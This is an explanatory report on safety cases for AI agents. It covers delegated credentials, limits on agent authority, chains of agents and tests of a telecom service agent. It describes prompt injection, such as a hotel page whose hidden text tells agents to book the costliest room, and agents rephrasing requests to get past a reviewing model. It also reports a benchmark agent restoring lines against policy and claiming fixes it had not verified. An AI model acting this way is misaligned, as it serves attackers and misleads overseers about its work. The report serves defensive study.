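Existing standards supply most of the parts. OAuth 2.0, the standard many apps use to get a user's permission to read their calendar, gives the app an access token to send with each request instead of the user's password. With an extension called token exchange, the token can identify both Maya and the agent. The agent sends an authorisation server one token that represents Maya and one that represents itself, and receives a new token with Maya as its subject and the agent in an "actor" field. Without that field, the token would identify only Maya,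 and the agent would be impersonating her.

Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, deals with the limits. Traditional OAuth permissions are short labels such as "purchases", which say nothing about price or destination. The extension allows a structured description of the transaction instead. A simplified credential for Maya's flight might contain:

```
issuer:    Maya's identity provider
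subject:   Maya, account 4821
actor:     travel agent 77
audience:  the booking service
expires:   2 March 2027, 18:00
grant id:  9130
authorization_details:
    type:           flight_purchase
    route:          London to Lisbon, return
    dates:          14 May to 21 May 2027
    max_total:      400 GBP
    max_purchases:  1
```

Who signs the delegation token matters for goal A. South and colleagues mainly describe the user signing it, but their appendix also considers having the provider issue it. The second arrangement is more practical because most people have no signing key, but the provider's signature proves only that somebody logged in as Maya pressed "allow".

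When the agent tries to buy a flight, the booking service checks the signature, the expiry date and the audience, and compares the flight with the limits. If the total is £410, the service refuses the purchase because it is over the limit. The service should also check that the sender is agent 77, because many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains a copy. NIST recommends protocols that tie a token to a secret key held by its legitimate user, so that a thief needs the key as well.

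Finally, the service records the purchase under Maya's identity, the agent's identity and the grant number. The steps support the safety case as follows:

| Step | Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya logs in | A | ID token; the provider's login settings | Someone else is using her account, or the money isn't hers to spend |
| The agent gets an identity | A | Registration record; agent's identity token | The supplier has changed the model behind the same identifier |
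| Maya grants authority | A | Signed credential; a copy of the screen she approved | The structured rule differs from what she meant |
| The service checks the purchase | B | Configuration of the check; results of policy tests | The agent has another way to pay |
| The service records the purchase | A and D | Log entry matched with the credential and the card statement | The entry shows that Maya permitted the purchase, not that she wanted it |

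The policy tests are requests that the service should refuse, such as a flight at £400.01, a flight to Madrid, or a purchase one minute after the credential expires. A second purchase with the same credential is a particularly useful test. The signature is still valid, so the service must have recorded the first use of grant 9130 in order to refuse the second.

If Maya gives similar credentials to two booking services, each can correctly sell the agent a £400 flight without knowing about the other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists "aggregation bounds", limits on what permitted actions may add up to, among the main unresolved gaps. Maya can limit total spending simply by having the agent make every payment with one card that has a £400 limit. There is no equivalent for personal information, which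 the agent might disclose one harmless detail at a time to different sites.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

An agent that works in Maya's browser, where she is already logged in, needs no credential. It can buy a flight or change her address because the browser can. This is ambient authority, meaning rights that a program has because of where it runs or whose account it uses, without anyone citing a particular grant. Companies also give agents ambient authority when they install them on employees' computers under the employees' accounts, which NIST describes as a common and convenient way to deploy them.

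Ambient authority makes the confused deputy problem worse. A confused deputy is a component that somebody leads into misusing rights it validly holds. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to alter that file, but the compiler used its own right without distinguishing whether it was acting for the system or for the user.

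A booking agent is more exposed to manipulation than a compiler because any page it reads can contain something that looks like a request. A hotel's page might include hidden text telling agents to reserve the most expensive room before comparing prices. If the agent obeys, it uses Maya's authority to serve the hotel's interests.

Surapani and colleagues therefore treat such text, known as prompt injection, as a way around authorisation. They argue that whenever an agent calls a tool, it matters who passed authority to whom and where the content that prompted the action came from. In Maya's case, the booking service can check the credential to verify that she authorised the agent, but even a perfect check would not show that a hotel's page prompted the purchase. Only the company whose software runs the agent could find that out.

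Limits on the grant reduce the damage. With the sample credential, the agent could not reserve the hotel room at all, because the credential covers only a flight. How much protection a grant gives depends on whether it is explicit or merely implied by the agent's situation, and on whether it has limits (scoped) or not (unscoped):

| | Unscoped | Scoped |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | The agent uses Maya's logged-in browser | The agent finds a prepaid card with £400 on it in a shared travel account |
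| Explicit | Maya signs a statement that the agent may act for her on the booking site | Maya signs the credential for one flight |

Implicit delegation weakens goal A, because nobody can produce the grant. If the delegation is unscoped and Maya has permitted everything, no action can fall outside the grant, so goal B is true but gives no assurance. The safety case then depends entirely on goal C, which concerns errors within the grant. A reviewer should therefore read the grant before relying on a perfect record of enforcing it.

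The limits also have to apply each time the agent acts. Surapani and colleagues contrast checking every tool call with giving the agent a broad credential at the start to use for whatever it does next. Like the refund shop's gate, the check has to cover every route to a purchase.

South and colleagues distinguish between limits on resources, such as which sites an agent may use, and limits on tasks. They recommend enforcing resource limits first, because ordinary software can apply them even if someone has tricked the model. Such software can easily enforce a price ceiling or a list of approved sites, but it can't easily enforce an instruction like "Find somewhere my parents would enjoy".

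### Permitted but not wanted

Suppose the agent buys a £390 flight that leaves at five in the morning and has a nine-hour layover in Madrid, although a direct flight was available for £260. The credential is valid, the price is under the limit and the log is accurate. Maya's permission covered this purchase, but she did not want it. The agent may have made a mistake or followed planted instructions, or Maya's plans may have changed since she signed.

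This is the most important defeater in the branch because further evidence for goals A and B cannot remove it. It undercuts the step from "authorised" to "acceptable". In the same way, a £45 refund for a vase can pass every rule at the gate even though the customer broke it. Goal C has to address this defeater with evidence about how often the agent chooses badly within its limits.

Maya could narrow the gap by adding rules about stops and departure times. But she would have to anticipate each problem, and South and colleagues warn that as a structured policy grows, people find it harder to check it against their original words. Strict rules also block good purchases. With a limit of £400, the agent must refuse a direct flight at £405 but is allowed to book the one through Madrid.

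The credential may also protect the booking service better than it protects Maya. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an agent's act if an outsider reasonably believed the principal had authorised it, even if the principal had not. South and colleagues hope that verifiable credentials will reduce the need to rely on appearances. The credential helps Maya if the service sells the agent a £600 flight, because the service could have read the limit, but it is evidence against her if she disputes the £390 flight. It is still uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents, though Air Canada has already been held liable for what its chatbot told a customer.

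### Asking the user to approve each action

Maya would probably reject the flight through Madrid if the agent had to show it to her first. For a single purchase, asking for her approval solves much of the problem, provided she sees the booking service's own data rather than the agent's summary. She also needs to see some alternatives, because a £390 return flight to Lisbon looks reasonable if she doesn't know there is one for £260.

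Approval works less well when the agent asks for it constantly. Suppose the agent asks Maya's permission for each site, form and payment, making 60 requests while arranging one holiday. If she reads one request in ten carefully and clicks "allow" on the rest, a single bad request has a 90% chance of getting through. If the agent asks only about the flight, the hotel and the hire car, she may well read all three requests. More approvals can therefore mean less control, even though each one is logged as consent. An auditor should check how many other requests she approved that day before giving much weight to any one approval.

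South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue, and NIST compares it with a known attack on login systems, in which an attacker who already has the password keeps sending the victim login notifications until the victim approves one to make them stop. NIST also warns that an agent's requests for help can become requests for passwords, which would let the agent impersonate the user after all.

A sensible compromise is to let fixed rules decide routine cases and ask the user only about especially sensitive actions and those the rules neither allow nor forbid. Somebody still has to decide which actions are sensitive, and a mistake either produces too many prompts or lets a serious action go ahead without the user's approval. For a holiday, it is reasonable to treat any non-refundable payment as sensitive.

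### How OpenAI runs persistent agents

Companies face the same trade-off with persistent agents, which work over long periods and may take thousands of actions between conversations with a person. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) says that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms for these agents by default, such as the open-source OpenClaw, and that organisations mainly ask for stronger common standards for security and governance first. Lin was announcing a product meant to meet that demand, but the caution is understandable given how much authority these agents can accumulate.

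In an account of how it secures the persistent agents it uses in its own work, OpenAI lists trusted control-plane services, sandboxing, automatic review, agent identity and observability. Separate identities are evidence for goal A because they let the company attach each grant to a particular agent. The control plane (the services that manage the agents) and the sandbox (an environment that restricts what an agent can reach) belong under goal B. Observability, the ability to see what agents are doing, contributes to goals D and E.

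The automatic review most directly addresses the difference between actions that are permitted and actions that are wanted. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains how it works in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox where it can either only read files or also change those in its workspace. It must ask for approval to do anything else. With automatic review switched on, a second agent, instead of a person, allows or denies the request and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer method or stop and ask the user.

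The reviewer takes account of what the user wanted, so it approves an action that looks risky if the user explicitly asked for it. A booking service can't check what the user wanted, because it receives the credential but not the conversation. At launch the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI has since surpassed. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and intention.

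Automatic review reduces fatigue. Inside OpenAI, Codex sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it saw, but that figure doesn't show what share of the harmful requests it caught. A reviewer that blocks ten harmful requests in a batch of 1,000 and approves the rest has a 99% approval rate, whether the batch contained ten harmful requests or fifty. Planting harmful requests, as RobotCorp did with code changes, would help measure the share it catches.

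Any such reviewer is less effective if the agent can try repeatedly. If it wrongly approves a harmful request 10% of the time, and the agent can rephrase the request twice after a refusal, the chance of approval rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, assuming that the attempts are independent. OpenAI limits this by automatically stopping a run after repeated denials. Stopping too early would waste useful work, however, because Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

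In a safety case, the reviewer's approval should not count as a grant of authority. OpenAI describes the feature as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. The evidence for goal A is the record that someone entitled to do so set the sandbox's limits and chose to let a model decide on exceptions. The reviewer's decisions belong under goal C, with a measured error rate. The reviewer checks only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. If a company put its booking site inside that boundary, the agent could buy flights without review.

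OpenAI has an easier problem than Maya's booking service because it can control the agents, their identities and many of the systems they use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions* describes a similar arrangement that OpenAI sells to other businesses, in which one access-management system covers both employees and agents. NIST considers consumer agents harder because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from a human.

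### Official standards for agent identity

Official guidance on agent identity and authorisation is at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds worked examples of security using commercial products, is considering a project on the subject. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper released in February, outlines the idea. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

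The centre has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. It now reviews feedback continuously, with no deadline for comments. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) where the concept paper had "AI". According to the page, the centre is still asking what the project should cover, whether it is feasible and whether a demonstration would be the best result. It has not yet published a draft project description. For now, a safety case cannot cite a finished NIST guideline on agent identity as evidence.

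NIST's specialists argue that companies can already use OAuth 2.0 and related standards to issue short-lived, narrowly limited credentials, and that the greater danger is that companies in a hurry will return to shared passwords and permanent keys. They also point to newer specifications, including one meant to keep permissions limited as agents pass tasks to other agents.

Common definitions of limits would help booking agents most. Rich Authorization Requests allows a field such as "max_total", but each type of transaction needs its own fields. South and colleagues leave standard definitions for common tasks to future work. Until travel companies agree on definitions, one service may count baggage fees towards Maya's £400 limit while another adds them afterwards, and both can show that they checked a valid credential.

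## Chains of agents: keeping authority limited when tasks are passed on

Maya's credential lets one agent buy one flight. If she asks for a whole holiday, her travel agent may pass the hotel booking to a second agent, which passes the payment to a third. Goal A now requires the payment agent's authority to be traceable to Maya, even though she has never heard of that agent. Goal B requires her limits to bind agents that did not exist when she signed. Goal C also becomes harder to meet, because an agent could misunderstand what she wanted at each hand-over.

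### DeepMind's proposal

Tomašev and colleagues argue that how closely anyone oversees a task should depend on its criticality (how much damage a failure would do), reversibility (whether anyone can undo it), and verifiability (how easily someone can check the result). An agent can search for hotels with standing permissions, but a large non-refundable payment calls for a permission that covers only that payment.

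Under the paper's rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent should also hand over a task only if somebody can check the outcome precisely. Otherwise, it should split the task into smaller pieces until each piece can be checked that way. An agent could hand over "Book a double room under £150 within a kilometre of the station", because somebody can check the room type, price and distance. "Find somewhere my parents would enjoy" has no such precise check, and splitting it into checkable pieces may leave out what the person wanted.

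Misunderstandings about what the user wants pass down a chain in much the same way. Suppose Maya mentions to her travel agent that her parents sleep badly and can't manage stairs. The travel agent asks the hotel agent for "a quiet double room, central, under £150", leaving out the stairs. The hotel agent finds one and tells the payment agent to pay for it. Her parents arrive to find their quiet room is on the fourth floor of a building with no lift, even though every agent followed its instructions and stayed within its limits.

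Tomašev and colleagues explain such failures with the "zone of indifference", a term from management theory for the range of instructions that people carry out without questioning them. A model's zone is wide because it complies with almost anything that its safety training and instructions do not rule out. The researchers want agents to stop and query requests that are permitted but ambiguous. That would not have helped here, since the hotel agent's instructions were clear but no longer mentioned the stairs. Surapani and colleagues also note that each hand-over may compress or lose the context. An easy remedy would be to send Maya's original words along with every summary, although every agent in the chain would then learn about her parents' health.

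The DeepMind researchers propose that an agent pass on only the authority that the subtask needs, with separate rules about which permissions it may grant at all. Accountability follows the contracts, so the travel agent answers to Maya for everything, including the payment agent's mistakes, and seeks redress from the hotel agent. Because the travel agent can't watch the payment agent directly, the hotel agent checks the payment and signs a report on it. The signature proves who wrote the report, but the report's reliability depends on how well the hotel agent checked the payment.

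Long chains would also have "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. An agent has no assets, so its acceptance of liability means something only if a company would pay the damages. The framework is a proposal, and the paper contains no experiment to show that agents organised in this way make fewer mistakes or that people would accept the extra checks.

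### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

Other researchers have built and tested the permissions part, which common agent software leaves out. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined four widely used products. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on delegated authority. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, ties each token to one server but does not narrow authority when one agent passes a task to another. They ran attacks only on LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specification.

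Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 hand-overs to a compromised sub-agent. The sub-agent could take all 8,100 possible actions if it inherited its parent's credential, and 1.5 on average if software outside the model limited its permissions to those the subtask needed. Both researchers work for a company that sells such software, and the contrast follows almost directly from the set-up, since an agent with every permission can do everything. Still, the simulation illustrates a benefit of limiting permissions, because the possible damage then depends on the size of the subtask rather than the size of a company's systems.

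The most extensively tested rules come from Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). At each hand-over, software outside the agents combines the sender's scope with the receiver's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

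The receiver keeps only the permissions that appear on both sides, but the prohibitions accumulate. In Maya's case, the result might be:

| | Travel agent's scope | Payment agent's role | Payment agent's scope for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Maya's calendar, Maya's card | Every customer's card | Maya's card |
| Actions | Read, search, pay | Pay, refund, change payee | Pay |
| Data | Personal, payment | Payment | Payment |
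| Forbidden combinations | Read and post publicly | Change payee and pay | Both |

Combining the scope with the role matters because the receiver often has more authority than the sender. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which an employee's assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes a harmless planning question to a specialist agent that can read full personnel records. If the question arrives without the employee's identity and permissions, the specialist may answer from records the employee could not open. Under Muruaga's rule, the specialist, while working on that question, could read only what the employee may read.

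Narrowing limits each agent separately. If the travel agent lets each of two sub-agents spend its full £900, they can spend £1,800 between them. Muruaga therefore adds budgets, such as ceilings on irreversible actions and on the length of the chain, and has the outside software keep count. Muruaga also proves that the resources a compromised agent can reach never grow from one hand-over to the next, though they may stay the same. The proof covers only a single line of agents, so a company whose chains branch must make sure that all the branches draw on one running total.

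Withdrawing authority must also end it for every agent in the chain at once. Otherwise, if Maya cancels the holiday, a payment agent waiting in a queue may still pay an hour later. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which withdrawing one grant withdraws every grant below it. Under the rules in *AGENTCAP* (2026), a chain is valid only if every link is valid at the same moment, and the software never relies on an earlier check.

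### Combinations and purposes

It may be reasonable to let an agent read confidential documents or to let it email outsiders, but an agent with both permissions can leak the documents. Muruaga's software keeps a history of the types of action taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. It also has a list of forbidden sequences of three or more steps, to catch leaks that involve intermediate steps. All the agents in a session share one history, so they can't get round a ban by each performing one part of the combination.

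The software also ties actions to a purpose. Whoever starts the session declares an objective, the resources and types of action it requires, and any exclusions. The software then compares each proposed action with this declaration, which no agent can alter. For an action to proceed, the agent must also have a verified identity in the chain, the request must belong to the current task, a person must have approved the action if it is high-impact, and the software must be able to record the action before carrying it out.

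The purpose check considers only the type of action, not its content. If Maya's task includes adding the trip to her calendar, a false calendar entry planted by an attacker counts as equally relevant. A declared purpose can also lift the ban on a pair of actions. If someone wants an agent to read a contract and send it to an outside lawyer, they have to permit both steps, and the pair rule no longer protects that session.

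### What the tests of Bounded Agents found

Muruaga used three public collections of attacks. One, AgentDojo, simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and the experiment covered 609 pairs of a user's task and an attack. Muruaga inserted the attack's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This is a good way to test a gate because the result depends very little on how well a particular model resists manipulation. For the other two, InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and Agent Security Bench, or ASB (400 cases), the software judged prepared attack calls, so the attack success rate without the software was 100% by construction.

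| Collection | Type of attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Sending out data or money | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
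| ASB | Disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| ASB | Stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |

The rules stopped attacks that needed a forbidden combination of actions. Most of the direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent got through because they needed only one action within the agent's scope, like the shop's refund for the broken vase. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, and the other four succeeded because the list of forbidden pairs didn't include reading followed by deleting.

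The zeros in the table therefore depend on the list. When Muruaga removed one pair from it, data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The results also depend on how the tools are labelled. All 60 stealthy attacks that survived in ASB used two tools that sent data out, which the experiment's classifier had labelled as tools that write data. A safety case that cites such results for goal B needs a separate argument that the company has listed every dangerous combination and labelled every tool correctly.

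The rules also blocked useful work. Across 949 pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the user task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the software refused them all. In banking, refusing them all cut completion from 69% to 50%. Muruaga had already corrected rules that blocked legitimate work in these settings, so a company starting with its own rules might see a larger drop at first.

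These three collections don't test hand-overs between agents. In a matched comparison on AgentDojo, Progent, a system that controls which tools an agent may use, also stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks, so the main results are little evidence of what the chain rules add. The evidence on chains is a set of 99 scenarios that Muruaga wrote, with two to eight hand-overs each. The software gave the expected answer in all of them, allowing 23 and refusing 76. This is a worthwhile check that the software follows its own rules, but it doesn't show how agents behave when they divide up real work. Muruaga also found that an attack spread over two sessions gets through, because the history restarts with each session.

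Tran-Truong and colleagues obtained similar results with their own system. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 test runs, and the software blocked it every time. In a study of longer conversations, leakage fell from 84% to 20%, and the agents completed all their tasks. The researchers also prove that if a destination is both permitted and visible to outsiders, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can prevent leaks to it. For example, an agent whose job is to post comments on a public website can put a secret in a comment. Preventing this requires checking the text itself, and that check will produce errors that belong under goal C.

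### Checking the whole chain at the moment of action

A signed credential records what was true when it was issued. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, instead store each delegation as a link in a constantly updated graph of people, agents and resources. An agent may open a document only if, at that moment, it has an active session in the part of the organisation the document belongs to, and an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects the agent to a human who may open the document.

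In one example, Alice may view a project's design document. She delegates this access until midnight to an agent called Planner, which delegates the reading to another agent called DocReader. When DocReader requests the document, the software checks for a chain of delegation from Alice through Planner to DocReader, checks that the time limit hasn't passed, and confirms the session. Suppose the document contains a planted instruction to publish the project's code. Even if DocReader tries to follow the instruction, it can't publish the code, because nobody has delegated access to the code to it.

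The graph lets the system check whether Alice herself still has access, which it could not do from her credential alone. If she leaves the project, every agent that depends on her permission loses access at its next request, and nobody has to track down old tokens. An auditor can also look up which agents can currently reach a folder. In tests with up to about 786,000 relations, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, although the average in the largest cases was about twice as long as without the agents. Ibrahim and Li measured speed but did not test the system against attacks.

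They prove that whenever the software lets an agent in, there is a permitted human at the head of a live chain and an active session in the right place. This strongly supports goal A, but the proof doesn't guarantee that authority narrows along the chain, because they leave each field to define what counts as a narrower scope. The check also requires only that some permitted human heads the chain, and that person may not be the one whose task the agent is doing. Suppose DocReader also works for Bob, who isn't allowed to read the document. Alice's delegation could still satisfy the check while DocReader works on Bob's task. The company could prevent this by giving DocReader a separate identity for each person it serves.

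The proposals mostly agree that software should preserve the chain of delegation, narrow authority at each step and keep evidence. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus.

### Adding up the promises

Even if every limit holds, the safety case still has to combine claims about several agents. Assume-guarantee reasoning does this by making each agent's guarantee conditional on the guarantees of the others. The payment agent is guaranteed to pay the right hotel if the hotel agent supplies the right booking, and the hotel agent is guaranteed to supply the right booking if the travel agent passes on what Maya wants. A supplier's component safety case has the same form. Each guarantee must match what the next agent's guarantee assumes. If the hotel agent is guaranteed to supply a room that is available, but the payment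 agent's guarantee assumes a room that Maya has approved, both agents can work as specified and still buy the wrong room.

Suppose a task involves five hand-overs, and each fails 1% of the time. The chance of at least one failure is at most

5 × 1% = 5%,

however the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If all five hand-overs fail on exactly the same occasions, it is only 1%. The simple sum is therefore a safe figure to use, and it costs little accuracy when the failures are rare. The 4.9% is also correct without independence if each 1% is the failure rate in cases where all the earlier hand-overs succeeded, which is the rate that assume-guarantee reasoning calls for.

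The company can also use the sum to set a target for each hand-over. To keep the failure rate of the whole chain below 1%, it could allow each hand-over a rate of 0.2%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 tests of each hand-over, with no failures.

Independence matters far more for back-up checks such as the Nimrod's three reviews, where harm occurs only if every check fails. Two checks that each miss 1% of errors will together miss 0.01% if they are independent, but up to 1% if they share a weakness. Even if only a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared blind spot, together they miss about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as many as independent checks would.

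Two agents built on the same model are likely to share blind spots, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few models could make many agents fail together. A company should therefore plant errors and count how many get past both checks, rather than multiply the two agents' miss rates. Confirming that no more than 0.01% of errors get past both would take about 30,000 planted errors, with at least one agent catching each of them.

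### Is a three-layer structure required?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a safe agent needs assume-guarantee reasoning applied to at least three separate layers. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents and bring them water if they need it. Before the robot observes anything, the first layer checks its plan against the carer's wishes and the home's rules, and rejects any visit planned for rest hours. The second checks present conditions and keeps the robot out of a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls movement and stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it.

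The researchers are right that these checks need information that arrives at different times. Inspecting a plan, for example, cannot reveal who will step into a corridor ten minutes later. But their proof that at least three layers are needed depends on three requirements they set themselves, one for each layer. They also count a single component that performs the checks in sequence as three hidden layers, so it is hard to imagine a counterexample.

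The requirements also suit a robot better than an office agent. Under the first, someone must decide whether the plan is authorised before the agent observes the world. But many agents choose their next step based on what they have just read, which may contain planted instructions. Muruaga's software deals with this by comparing every action with the declared purpose. The third layer was designed for continuous movement, so it adds little to a refund, where the gate checks an order and pays once.

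The paper contains no experiments, and its figures are illustrative. If the layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, the simple sum of their failure rates implies that the robot is safe at least 77% of the time. The paper presents a second formula as a tighter lower bound, but it gives 83.0%, which is higher than the paper's exact value of 82.6% for the same case. The second formula is an upper bound because it allows for two layers failing together but leaves out the chance that all three do. Another formula, also described as exact, gives 85.7%, so the assumed figures can't all be true together. The simple sum is sound, but the second formula is unsuitable for a safety case.

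Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture covers only single agents. For several agents, they would add a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified human, which is close to what Ibrahim and Li's graph does. So by their own argument, three layers would not be enough for Maya's holiday.

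## A telecom service agent: what tests of its behaviour establish

The refund for the broken vase and Maya's flight through Madrid both pass every check on authority. In a safety case they fall under goal C, which states that wrong actions within the grant are rare enough. Evidence for goal C has to come from observing what the agent does. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) used 456 recorded runs of a telecom company's service agent to work out how much such evidence can prove.

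The runs come from the telecom part of τ²-bench, a public set of test tasks for agents. A simulated customer reports a fault, such as a phone with no mobile data. The agent looks up records, makes changes to the account and tells the customer what to try on the handset. The agent attempted each of the 114 tasks four times. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the customer was GPT-4.1. Both models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so their failure rates are a poor guide to today's agents, and the study is more useful as evidence about the tests.

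### Two mistakes

In one run, the agent looks up a suspended line and reads that its contract ended on 31 January 2025. After the customer pays an overdue bill, the agent restores the line, even though company policy forbids restoring a line whose contract has ended. It also transfers the customer to a human colleague. The benchmark scores the run as a complete success because its check for this task requires only the transfer.

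In another run, the customer has no connection. The agent reads that the customer has used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and says the limit has not been reached. It tries the network mode, the VPN, roaming and a restart, but none of them helps. It checks the usage again, finds the same figure, tells the customer there is plenty of data left, and then sells a one-gigabyte top-up for $2. The agent had looked up the price and checked the usage first, and the top-up was below the two-gigabyte maximum, so the sale broke none of the rules Huang took from the policy. But the only reason to sell a top-up is that the data has run out, and the agent had read twice that it hadn't. The benchmark marked this run as a failure, but a check on outcomes cannot show that the agent acted against what it had read.

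A checker has to compare the agent's actions with the policy to catch the restored line, and with the reasons for them to catch the top-up. Huang counts an action as supported only if the conversation so far contains an argument for it and everything that argument rests on still holds. The argument for the top-up rests on "the data has run out", which both readings contradict.

### What the agent, the gate and the assessor can check

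The agent has access only to the text it has written and received so far. A gate has the same history and receives each proposed action before it takes effect, but can only allow or refuse it. An assessor reads the complete log afterwards, sometimes with information the agent never had, such as which fault the benchmark introduced.

Huang proves a simple principle about all three. A checker can give an exact verdict only if its information settles the question. If two situations look identical to the checker, but the agent has met the requirement in one and broken it in the other, the checker must get one of them wrong. This determines who can check what:

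| Requirement | Who can settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never restore a line after reading that its contract has ended | Gate or assessor | The history up to the restoration is enough |
| Never sell a top-up that the agent's own readings contradict | A checker that follows the agent's reasons, during the run or afterwards | A list of actions leaves out the reasons |
| Run a diagnostic after every repair | Assessor | The diagnostic may still come later in the run |
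| Check app permissions when they are relevant to the fault | Assessor with the benchmark's notes | The agent and the gate don't know the planted fault |
| Never restore a line whose contract has really ended | None of them | The company's record may be wrong or out of date |

The problem in the last row also affects the refund shop. Its safety case defines a wrong refund by what actually happened, but the order system doesn't record who broke the vase. Staff who review a sample of refunds may have to ask for a photograph or phone the customer. Otherwise they will only measure how well the agent applied the policy to what customers claimed.

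Huang writes the rule about ended contracts as a formula:

G ∀ℓ ( e(ℓ) ⇒ G ¬Exec(resume(ℓ)) ).

Here ℓ is a phone line, e(ℓ) means a record has shown that the line's contract has ended, and Exec(resume(ℓ)) means the agent restores the line. G means "at every point from now on" and ¬ means "not". In words, once a record has shown that a line's contract has ended, the agent must not restore it for the rest of the run.

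In this form the rule concerns the future, so nobody can confirm compliance until the run is over. A gate has to decide immediately. Fortunately, the rule has an equivalent that looks backwards:

G ∀ℓ ( Exec(resume(ℓ)) ⇒ ¬O e(ℓ) ),

where O means "at some point up to now". Whenever the agent restores a line, no record so far has shown that its contract has ended. A gate can apply this test to each proposed restoration, as long as it keeps the earlier records.

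### Why a gate can forbid but not compel

When Huang replayed the recorded restorations through such a gate, it blocked all 30 that broke the rule. The count of 30 breaches in 456 runs describes only those runs. The gate blocks every restoration that breaks the rule, however the model behaves, as long as every restoration passes through it and its history is complete. In the refund shop's terms, the gate moves this rule from goal C to goal B.

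A gate can't do the same for a duty to act, because it can refuse actions but can't make the agent take them. The agent failed to run a diagnostic after a repair in 23 of the 435 runs where this rule applied. The company could turn part of this duty into a prohibition by having the gate refuse to close the customer's ticket until a diagnostic has run, but the agent could still leave the ticket open and the customer waiting.

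The replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have explained the problem to the customer, looked for another route or claimed that the line was working. An agent with a gate is a new deployment, and Huang had no complete runs of it. The company would have to repeat its other tests with the gate in place, because a refusal changes the rest of the conversation.

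### Four ways of checking the runs

Huang began with the benchmark's own check and added others one at a time:

| Check | What it looks for | Runs flagged | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's check | A wrong outcome or a missing required action | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of 19 rules from the policy and troubleshooting guide | 338 | 391 |
| Support check | Top-ups and claims of success that the agent's own readings do not support | 117 | 401 |
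| Monitor | Patterns typical of runs that the benchmark fails | 183 | 407 |

The totals grow more slowly than the individual counts because the checks often flag the same runs. The rule checker leaves out a twentieth rule, about formatting, which the agent broke in 452 runs.

Many of the rules concern the order of troubleshooting, so the breaches in 338 runs are not evidence of dangerous behaviour in all of them. For example, in 118 of 218 relevant runs the agent failed to confirm that a SIM card worked after the customer reseated it, which is careless but hardly dangerous. The rules are also one person's audited interpretation of the policy. A safety case would have to weigh each type of breach by the harm it causes, as the refund shop does in pounds.

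The failures on the contract rule are more serious. In 32 runs, the agent read that the contract had ended. It restored the line in 30 of them, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. The best models now score about 99% on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. A model could reach that score and still restore lines after their contracts had ended, because the benchmark often counts such runs as successes.

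The support check mostly found claims of success that the agent had not verified. Of its 181 claims that the fault was fixed, the agent made 123 without a healthy diagnostic result after its last change. Some of these claims may have been true, but the agent had no good basis for them. The benchmark passed 71 of the 117 runs that this check flagged.

A company that tests only outcomes therefore measures only part of what goal C needs. Huang expresses this as a bound:

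P(breach) ≤ P(bad outcome) + P(breach with a good outcome).

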